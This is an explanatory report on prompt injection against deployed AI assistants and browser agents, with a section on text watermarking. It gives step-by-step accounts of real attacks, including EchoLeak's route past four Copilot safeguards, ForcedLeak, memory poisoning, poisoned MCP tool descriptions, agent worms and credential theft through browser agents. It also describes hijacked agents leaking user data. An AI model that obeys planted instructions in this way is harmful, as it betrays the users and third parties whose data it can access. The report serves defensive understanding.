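# Prompt Injection and Text Watermarking in Deployed Language-Model Products

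## What are prompt injection and watermarking, and whom do they concern?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies build such models into chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and programs that handle a person's email. These products have two security problems. The first is prompt injection, in which an outsider writes an instruction on a web page or in an email, and a product that reads it may carry out the instruction against the user's interest. The second is that a reader cannot tell for certain, from a paragraph of plain text alone, whether a person or a model wrote it. The main technical answer to this second problem is a text watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that the holder of a secret key can test for.

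Both subjects took shape in 2022. On 3 May, the security firm Preamble privately reported injection attacks on the model GPT-3 to its maker, OpenAI, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The public learned of such attacks in September, when Riley Goodside, an early experimenter with GPT-3, posted examples. Goodside asked the model to translate into French a text that told it to ignore the request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the request warned of this trick. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a program pastes a stranger's input into a command and the input runs as part of the command. That November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson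 described a watermark for GPT's output in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. OpenAI already had a working prototype of it.

### How a product turns a request into text

Language models read and write in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Aaronson put GPT's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. A model's context is everything available to it when it chooses the next token. In a typical product, the context begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The user's request comes next, and then any material the product has fetched, such as a web page or a file. Conventional programs take different kinds of data through separate inputs, but a language-model product joins them all into one sequence, with only textual separators between the parts (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats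 in LLM Agents*).

From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The company's server draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and the computation starts again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the server always picks the most probable token.

Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word is unlikely to be "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" would both fit. If the model gives each of these two a probability of 0.5, the entropy is exactly 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If it gives "overcast" 0.9 and "grey" 0.1, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. After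 "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits, so the entropy is close to zero.

This randomness affects both watermarking and prompt injection. A watermark can only be placed where several next words are plausible, so a weather report has more room for one than a list of book titles. An attacker's text may fail on one try and work on the next, because the same context does not always produce the same output. Testers therefore have to count successes over many attempts.

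### Agents, injections and jailbreaks

A simple chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it, while an agent can also take actions. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that the term "agent" has no settled definition, but provisionally describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

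Wang and colleagues describe the agent's work as a loop. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request, and it may fetch background material and write out its reasoning about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and the inputs to give it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to take its next step. In Willison's example, a user tells an email assistant to find the latest message with a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner. The assistant must search for the email and read it before sending anything, so someone else's text enters the same context as the user's request. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text there. Agents that operate a web browser read even more text written by strangers. Anthropic counts every page, embedded document and advertisement as a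 possible carrier of instructions, and the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

In direct prompt injection, the user attacks the developer's application by typing text that overrides the developer's instructions. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to repeat its instructions, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

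In indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user through material that the product reads on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, "not the user nor the AI", and likens the attack to the social engineering behind phishing emails. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a study of agents that act unprompted, attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in which content steers the agent although its source has no right to direct it. The attacker needs no direct access to the product. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a line, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve it.

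A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its safety rules, for instance to get instructions for making a weapon. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often confuse it with prompt injection, although the attackers have different goals. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents, points out that a model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse, because the request itself is harmful. An agent under indirect injection, however, has a harmless request to complete. It must ignore the planted text and still use the legitimate material around it, so refusing everything would count as a failure.

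Willison therefore warns that a company might buy a filter trained on jailbreaks and believe it has dealt with injection. Such a filter could stop a disguised request for napalm but let through a polite sentence asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. That sentence is an attack only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can access.

In practice, many writers call any trick played on a model a prompt injection. Willison tried to correct this usage in March 2024 but doubted that it was still possible. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap, because a user who overrides the developer's instructions may also want forbidden content. The Frontier Model Forum's definition of direct injection covers both. Indirect injection is easier to distinguish from jailbreaking because the attacker and the user are different people.

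### Watermarks, metadata and detectors of style

In the weather sentence, a random number normally determines whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". With the kind of watermark Anthropic uses in its Claude models, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. Either word can still appear, and readers notice no difference. But over a few hundred such choices, someone with the key can check whether the words match it more often than chance would explain. Anthropic and other companies adopted such watermarks in 2026 to comply with EU law.

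People confuse text watermarking with several other techniques, including the insertion of hidden characters, which take up no visible space on the screen. A text watermark consists of the words themselves, so unlike hidden characters, it survives if somebody retypes the passage from a printed page.

Signed metadata is another way to mark content. Content Credentials, for example, are cryptographically signed notes attached to a file to record where it came from. They follow an open standard called C2PA, and both camera makers and AI companies use them. A watermark stays with a paragraph that somebody copies into an email, but these notes are separate from the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a screenshot, a format conversion or even saving the file again can strip them.

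The confusion between watermark detectors and AI-text classifiers probably matters most, because schools and editors may treat the two results alike. A classifier such as Pangram uses no key and checks for stylistic habits common in model prose, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". It can therefore be tried on text from any model, watermarked or not, but it only detects a resemblance, and a person may happen to write that way. A watermark detector tests for a watermark made with one company's key. If it finds none, the text may still come from another company's model, or from that company's model but be too short or too heavily edited to test.

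### Two measures

Testers usually score an injection attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a tester attacks 20 tasks ten times each, and 10 of the 200 attempts succeed, spread across eight tasks. The success rate is 5% per attempt but 40% per task.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and found an attack success rate of zero. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts. Zero in 129 is a strong result, but by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the true rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%. Real attackers can also look for other kinds of scenarios.

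The key measure for a watermark detector is its false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly reports as marked. Suppose a detector with a 1% false-positive rate checks 1,000 student essays and finds 90 of the 100 that are watermarked. It also flags 9 of the 900 unmarked essays, so one flag in eleven is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays are watermarked, the same detector produces about 9 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. Even with a low false-positive rate, a flagged student can therefore have about an even chance of having been wrongly flagged, depending on how common marked essays are. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate in its guide to Claude's marks.

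### Who bears the risk

Users have the most to lose from indirect injection because the agent acts with their permissions. The more it can access, the more damage it can do. A hijacked translation tool is a nuisance, but a hijacked assistant with access to an inbox can leak its contents. Leaking private data to an attacker is called exfiltration, and it also harms third parties, such as colleagues whose messages are in the inbox. In the CV example, honest applicants also lose out. Developers bear the risk of direct injection and are responsible for how much an agent is allowed to do. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it because they think an embarrassing answer is the model maker's problem. Users who connect tools from different sources are at even greater risk, since no single vendor has checked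 the combination.

A watermark should protect people harmed by undisclosed machine text. Aaronson had in mind teachers facing plagiarism, readers of mass-produced propaganda, and anyone whose style a forger might imitate to incriminate them. But a detector also puts other people at risk by wrongly implicating them, and not only through false positives. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry the full watermark because Claude chose every English word, even though the ideas and argument are the student's own. Proofreading leaves a much weaker trace, often too weak to detect. Anthropic describes a detected watermark as a sign that Claude may have processed a text, which does not prove that Claude composed it.

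Both defences face opponents who adapt. OpenAI's security chief, in a statement that Willison quotes, expected adversaries to spend "significant time and resources" on attacking its agent, and OpenAI compares these attacks to online scams, which change as their targets grow wary. In the lecture that introduced the watermark, Aaronson said that it would survive small edits but that enough effort would defeat it, for example by having another AI paraphrase the text. So a test against last year's attacks, or against text that nobody has tried to disguise, will make either defence look more effective than it is.

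Prompt injection attackers can learn faster than people trying to remove a watermark. An attacker can open an account with a public agent, try one text after another and watch what the agent does. Someone trying to remove Claude's watermark gets no such feedback for now, because Anthropic limits its detector to selected organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. The restriction also prevents a student accused because of a detection from running the test independently.

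## How does text in an email or web page take over an AI assistant?

An indirect attack does harm only if several steps succeed. The attacker plants text where a product will read it, the product retrieves the text, the model follows it as an instruction, and a tool carries out the instruction. An attacker who wants data also needs a way to receive it.

Suppose an email assistant has to find a travel itinerary and forward the flight number, as in Willison's example. An attacker sends the user an email that looks like an itinerary but also contains an instruction to forward recent messages from the bank to an outside address. The attacker needs only the user's email address to do this, and some products require even less. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) studied agents that read a company's error logs and repair faults. Programs often copy a user's input into the error message, so anyone who can make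 the program fail can write to the log. A company can't do much to keep attackers from submitting such text, because it has to accept mail and form entries from strangers.

The planted email has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. The attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask about, or write something that matches many questions. The developer could limit the search to known senders, but the assistant might then miss the airline's real email.

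Once the email is in the context, the attacker needs wording that this model will follow. Training and filters can help, but models differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions. Shah wrote 32 malicious log entries by hand and tried each five times on eight models. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials with harmless logs, so its high rate partly reflects a tendency to run any command that looks like a repair step.

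The attacker also needs an assistant with a suitable tool and permission to use it. If the email assistant could only read messages, the attacker could distort its answer but could not make it forward anything. The software that runs the tool could also ask the user for confirmation before sending mail to a new address. Shah tried a weaker measure, instructing the models to investigate and report without fixing anything. With that instruction, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%.

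In this example, the data leaves through the tool that sends email, and a list of approved recipients would block that route. An assistant that cannot send email may still leak data through a web address. If the assistant or the user's browser opens an address containing the stolen text, the owner of the server at that address can read the text in the server's log. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, outside text and a way to send data out.

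A defender can stop the theft at any one of these steps, but the defense has to work every time because the attacker can keep sending emails.

### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). Until then, most researchers studying injection had assumed that the attacker was the user. The team tested the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and chat applications they had built on OpenAI models, including GPT-4. The team's own applications could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes.

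Researchers tested Bing Chat through a browser sidebar that let the model read the page the user had open. They put instructions in a part of the page's code that the browser does not display. One instruction told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. In one session, a user asked about the weather. Bing Chat asked what they did for work, learned that they were a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under their own name. It then offered a link with the name encoded in the address. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not block the same kind of text when it came from a page.

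The results were weaker against GitHub Copilot. A planted comment in a software package could change the code Copilot suggested, but the effect shrank considerably in larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work. They did not measure success rates, and their own applications ran on prepared content. To avoid harming other users, they planted nothing on the public web. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attack required.

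### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot query it, but they can email an employee who can. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, used this to build an attack they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

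The attack started with an email that had to be in the employee's mailbox when they asked Copilot about a related topic. To make a related question likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many workplace topics, such as leave and staff induction. "Zero-click" here means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, but they still had to use Copilot.

Microsoft had put several checks in the way, and the attack got past each of them:

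- A classifier screened incoming text for injections. The researchers phrased the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, because an attacker could write stolen data into the address. It failed to recognise a less common way of writing the same link.
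- The user's browser would only load images from a list of approved sites. One of them was a Microsoft Teams service that fetched other web addresses on request.
- Copilot normally named the sources of an answer. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons.

The email instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and write it into an image's address. When the answer appeared, the browser automatically tried to load the image. The request went to the approved Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the information in the address. The user would have seen, at most, a broken image.

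This route would have failed if the browser's list had excluded the Teams service, even though the model had already obeyed the attacker. The link would have remained, but a user would have had to click on it. Ravia sees the main fault earlier in the chain, where an email from outside the organisation could direct the model to information from inside it. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends separating outside email from internal documents in the context and labelling it as untrusted, but the label only works if the model treats the email accordingly. Keeping outside email out of answers that use internal files would be safer, but it would make Copilot less useful to anyone whose work involves customers.

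Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attack on a customer.

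EchoLeak went beyond earlier prompt injection attacks by providing a complete route for stealing data from Copilot that needed no click and got past four separate safeguards. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection turned into a practical means of stealing data from a product in use, but that seems too strong. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and an earlier email attack on Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, differed mainly in that the user had to click a link.

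### Hidden text, images and tool descriptions

The EchoLeak email could contain visible instructions because the attack did not require anyone to read it. An attacker who puts text in a web page or shared document may have to hide it from people reading the same material. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods: giving the text nearly the same colour as the background, and using Unicode characters that many applications do not display but the model still receives as tokens. Developers can remove these characters before the text reaches the model, which is much easier than recognising a malicious sentence made of ordinary words.

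Attackers can also encode an instruction so that a filter looking for suspicious phrases misses it. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to decode an instruction from Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and then follow it.

If a model accepts images, an attacker can also hide instructions in them, either as faint lettering or as small pixel changes that a person would not notice but that alter the model's output. A filter that checks only text would miss both. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had some success steering LLaVA, a small model that accepts images.

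A poisoned tool description enters the context before the user has asked for anything. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies a description of each tool, and the agent's software loads these descriptions into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. Whoever runs the server can include instructions in a description. *MCPTox* (2025) tested this attack with tools from 45 real servers. The most susceptible agent followed the planted instructions in more than 72% of tests, and every agent refused in fewer than 3%.

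This attack requires the user to install a tool, which an email attack does not. Reviewing the tool before installation may not help. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the protocol does not tie a tool to a fixed version of its description, so a server can supply harmless text during the review and malicious text later. *MCPXKIT* (2025) notes that the firm Invariant Labs first proposed this attack, which security researchers call a "rug pull". An agent's software could prevent it by storing the approved description and asking the user to approve any change.

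### Hand-written and optimised attacks

People wrote the EchoLeak email and Shah's log entries. Wang and colleagues classified 37 papers on injection attacks and found that 23 used text written by hand or generated by simple rules. The other 14 used automated optimisation, in which a program tries many versions of the text and keeps those that work best.

A hand-written attack needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker needs to place the text where the assistant will read it, and having an account on the product makes the attack easier to test.

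Some optimised attacks need the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The attacker chooses a desired output y, such as a particular tool call, and uses a program to search for a text s that makes y as probable as possible in a context c. The program does this by minimising −log p(y | c, s). It uses the weights to calculate which token substitutions in s are likely to reduce this quantity, makes a promising one, and repeats the calculation. The resulting text is often gibberish. Outsiders do not have the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, so they have to optimise against an open model and hope that the text also works on the closed one.

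Other methods need only repeated queries. The program submits a version of the text, checks whether the attack succeeded or how close it came, and revises the text. Eight of the 14 optimisation papers used this approach. An attacker can use it against a closed product, but the vendor may notice or limit a large number of attempts.

### Instructions that stay in memory

An injection normally ends with the conversation, when the product discards the context. But many assistants save notes about the user for later sessions, and an injection can persist in those notes. Greshake and colleagues showed this in one of their GPT-4 applications, where an injection caused the model to store part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which compromised it again.

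*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attackers can use a document to plant a false memory about the user and make the assistant act on it. The memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand or wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. For the attack to work, the assistant must store the memory, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. The study compared a hand-written attack, disguised as a user review, with a template found by repeated queries, in which one model proposed wordings, a second reviewed the failures, and the first revised its proposals.

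The search greatly increased the attack's success against models that resisted the hand-written text. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 4.2% of attempts with the hand-written attack and 99.8% with the optimised one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 0% and 64.2%. DeepSeek V4-Pro already stored 79% with the hand-written attack, so the search had less room to raise its rate. Claude was far more resistant to false memories meant to trigger actions, such as uploading files. It stored 6.5% of these even under the optimised attack, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5.

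The assistant retrieved a stored memory in at least 90% of cases when the user later raised a related subject, but in no more than 18% when the subject was unrelated. Across all stages of the attack, false preferences and beliefs affected 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model, while the range for actions was 3% to 66%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 stored the memory on each. They had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so this confirms that real products are vulnerable but does not give a typical success rate.

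A false memory also has to compete with everything else the assistant has stored. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious text in the first of a series of tasks and tracked its effects on later ones, using GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. Without optimisation, the text led to the attacker's goal in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. Optimising the text raised this to between 30% and 71%. They then filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand and mixed tasks of different kinds. Under these conditions, the attack succeeded in no later tasks with one memory system. With the worst-affected system, it succeeded in 45% of runs but only about 5% of individual tasks. Tests with a nearly empty memory therefore probably exaggerate the danger to long-standing users, though a single success may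 be enough for the attacker if the task is paying an invoice.

The underlying weakness is that a saved note doesn't record where it came from. An assistant can save a sentence from a stranger's document as something "the user prefers", and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents later retrieve such entries without checking their source. Recording the source of every memory would help, as would asking the user before saving one.

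### Spread from one agent to another

An injection can also spread if the hijacked agent writes something that other agents read. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated email assistant that read a malicious message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them. In March 2024, other researchers built Morris II, a worm for email assistants that copied its own instructions into outgoing messages. Later experiments tested agents in wider use. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spread through several agents in the ecosystem around OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between different agent programs through files that the agents saved and later reread, without any human action.

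To spread, such a worm needs agents that read text from strangers and send messages without approval. Each infected agent must also infect more than one new agent on average. If an infected agent writes to ten others and each has a 5% chance of following the instruction, it infects an average of 0.5 new agents and the outbreak dies out. At 20% it infects two, and the number of new infections doubles with every round. A modest improvement in a model's resistance could therefore stop an epidemic while leaving individual users exposed. Requiring approval for outgoing messages would also slow the spread, as long as people read what they approve.

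### Is it malware?

Persistence and spread are familiar features of computer viruses. Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) argued on 14 January 2026 that the name "prompt injection" hides this resemblance, and proposed "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware. In conventional security, a "kill chain" divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. The version of the paper by Brodt and colleagues has seven:

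1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak or similar trick gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the injected text makes the model find out which data and tools are available.
4. Persistence: the text survives for later use.
5. Command and control: the attacker can send new instructions to the hijacked product.
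6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, runs code or causes other harm.

Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 of the attacks went through four or more stages, although their table adds up to 22. None went through more than five. The table counts no attacks with at least four stages among the three from 2023, seven among the 12 from 2024, and 15 among the 21 from 2025 and January 2026.

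These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a stage. Brodt and colleagues count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistence, because the assistant might retrieve it again. Without that rule, five of the 22 attacks, including EchoLeak, would drop to three stages. They also count Copilot's automatic mixing of outside email with internal data as EchoLeak's privilege escalation, although the product normally worked that way. The trend is uncertain too, because Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. The increase shows what researchers have managed to build, but not how often criminals do the same.

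The comparison with malware works best for worms and poisoned memories, which persist or spread. It is weaker for remote control, because only two of the 36 attacks let the attacker keep sending new instructions through the model. In several others, the injection ran code on the victim's machine and the attacker then installed conventional malware, so the later stages did not involve the language model. Injected text is also less dependable than a conventional program. When the product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix a vulnerability for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, without waiting for users to install an update.

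Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge stages, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the chain as an optional way of looking at an attack. The practical advice from Brodt and colleagues applies whether or not an attack is described as a chain. They recommend assuming that some malicious text will get into the context and limiting what it can do from there. In their review, developers of defences had given far more attention to the first two stages than to several of the later ones. They found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance.

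## What attacks have been found against real products?

Most public evidence about prompt injection comes from researchers who attack products to show that it can be done. Between July 2025 and September 2026, they published at least a dozen demonstrations against browser agents and office assistants from most of the large vendors. The rest comes from scans that look for text planted on the web for AI agents, and from reports of people who lost data or money. Most of the text the scans found was harmless or crude. A few reports trace a live campaign in detail, but confirmed victims are rare.

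### Browser agents

Under the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, a browser stops code from one site from reading or altering another site's content, even if the user has both open or one page contains the other. A webmail page can therefore show an advertisement without letting the advertiser read the mail. A browser agent undoes this separation because it reads the mail and the advertisement together, much as the user sees them, and clicks and types with the user's authority. If text in the advertisement causes the agent to copy the mail into the advertiser's form, the browser treats the form as if the user had filled it in.

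Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026, using web pages they had built for the tests. In four of the browsers, the agent read content that the page had embedded from another site: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas, where the outer page could steal from the embedded one and the embedded page could steal from the outer one. Theft by the embedded page is more worrying, because sites with private data usually refuse to be embedded in other sites' pages, but many of them carry embedded advertisements.

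On the other three, the agent had the access an attacker would need, but the researchers had no working injection and had not tried hard to find one. In their basic test, they asked each agent to do whatever the page instructed. Atlas complied and the other three refused. For all four products, the same-origin policy now protects the user only as well as the model resists injection. This is weaker than a rule enforced in the browser's code, which blocks every attempt, because a model that usually refuses may still comply with some.

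The remaining browsers, Brave, Edge and Firefox, did not pass embedded content to the agent, so no prompt could make the model leak it. This is easiest to check in Firefox, which shows the user the prompt it sends, containing only the text of the outer page. Firefox's agent was also the most limited of the seven. Edge's agent could read every open tab but would not type into pages. At the other extreme, Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the screen showed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which can also run its own code inside a page.

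The security firm LayerX used a different attack, which it named BioShocking after a video game. Its researchers built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent was acting as if the usual rules did not apply, the puzzle instructed it to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's private code repository, where the agent was already logged in, and the agent returned login credentials. The attack worked on all six tools tested: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension. None flagged the theft as a breach of its rules, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, published on 24 June.

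The credentials were in a dummy file, and the user had to ask the agent to play the game. LayerX gives no success rate, so the test shows that each tool could fail but not how often. Even so, the result is a useful check on the Washington study. LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic on 26 January 2026, at about the time Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude for Chrome refused a plain instruction on a page. A tool's resistance to obvious injections is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists devious ones.

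OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas. Anthropic issued a patch, but LayerX says it failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. The makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered, although LayerX had written to them almost eight months before publication.

By August, researchers had working attacks on the products in which the Washington team had found only the preconditions. Callahan reports in the news site Forkast that the firm Zenity Labs hijacked Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge with instructions hidden in a web page. The user only had to visit the page, and some vendors declined to patch. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) replaces the hand-written injection with an automated search, in which a model keeps rewriting the planted text until a browser agent carries data from one site to another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (October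 2026) tests permission screens and reports that text on a page led browser agents to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned.

Other attacks on browser agents require the user to install a malicious browser extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July, by methods that included hijacking Claude for Chrome and memory poisoning. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that it never checked whether the click came from a person. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. This happened silently if the user had let Claude act without asking. A conventional fix is for Claude for Chrome to reject clicks that the browser labels as generated by a script.

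In Manifold's attack, the attacker forges a click and doesn't need to plant any text, so it is not strictly prompt injection. But it abuses the same privilege, the assistant's standing access to the user's accounts. More attacks of this type followed, including one that Ofonagoro (2026) described in September in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*. It affected agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude.

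### Business assistants

Salesforce, which makes software for keeping track of a firm's customers, offers a web form where potential customers can leave their details. In 2025 the security firm Noma found that an attacker could type an instruction into this form, and it would stay in the customer database until an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to work on the entry. Agentforce then followed both the employee's request and the attacker's instruction. It looked up confidential details of other potential customers and sent them out in the address of an image (The Hacker News, 2025). Noma named the attack ForcedLeak.

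As with EchoLeak, the stolen data left through an address that the product trusted. Salesforce kept a list of approved sites, but the registration of one had lapsed, and the researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the expired domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. The fix blocks the route the researchers used but does not stop Agentforce from following instructions submitted through the form, so an attacker who finds another way to send data out could use the same form.

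That happened within months, at least in the laboratory. In April 2026 the firm Capsule Security published two attacks that also began with public forms, one against Agentforce again and the other against Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for companies to build their own agents. In the Copilot Studio attack, an outsider could fill in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared documents, and make the agent that processed it send out company data. The attacker needed no account, and no employee had to click on anything. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record of this flaw (CVE-2026-21520), rates its severity 7.5 out of 10.

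Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times reported in April that the patch had not fully prevented data from leaking. Microsoft's record lists an official fix, but that does not establish whether the fix was complete. For Agentforce, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also made human confirmation the default before an agent acts by email. The confirmation step is more valuable because it also applies to attack wordings that nobody has tried yet.

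Attackers can also deliver injections by email. In July 2025 Zenity Labs copied a showcase Copilot Studio agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. The researchers emailed an injection to their copy, and it replied with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the result sobering. The test shows that an agent of that design could leak data, but Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own system, which may have had other safeguards.

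In a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak had affected, an employee only had to click a link for the attacker to take emails, security codes and files that Copilot could search. The attack combined a prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw. Microsoft fixed this problem too, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026).

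### Planted text on the open web

To find out what prompt injections people are attempting outside demonstrations, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. A program first picked out pages with phrases typical of prompt injection, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these pages were articles about prompt injection, so Google's model Gemini then judged whether each phrase fitted the page or looked out of place, and people reviewed what was left.

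Much of the rest was not meant to harm anyone. Some site owners had hidden joke instructions that change an assistant's tone, or had asked AI tools to include certain facts in their summaries. Others told assistants to recommend their business over competitors, or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the files on the reader's computer. Google thought the destructive commands were unlikely to work. It attributed most of these pages to individuals who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and it found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

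Google also reported that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though it gave no absolute numbers. The increase supports Google's view that interest is growing, but users can't infer from it how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

The low skill that Google observed may also be partly due to its method, since searching for stock phrases finds only the attackers who use them. The search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI, and Google warns that it may have missed unusual wordings. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, everything behind a login, and private email. The survey is therefore good evidence that amateurs are trying injection, but much weaker evidence that professionals are not.

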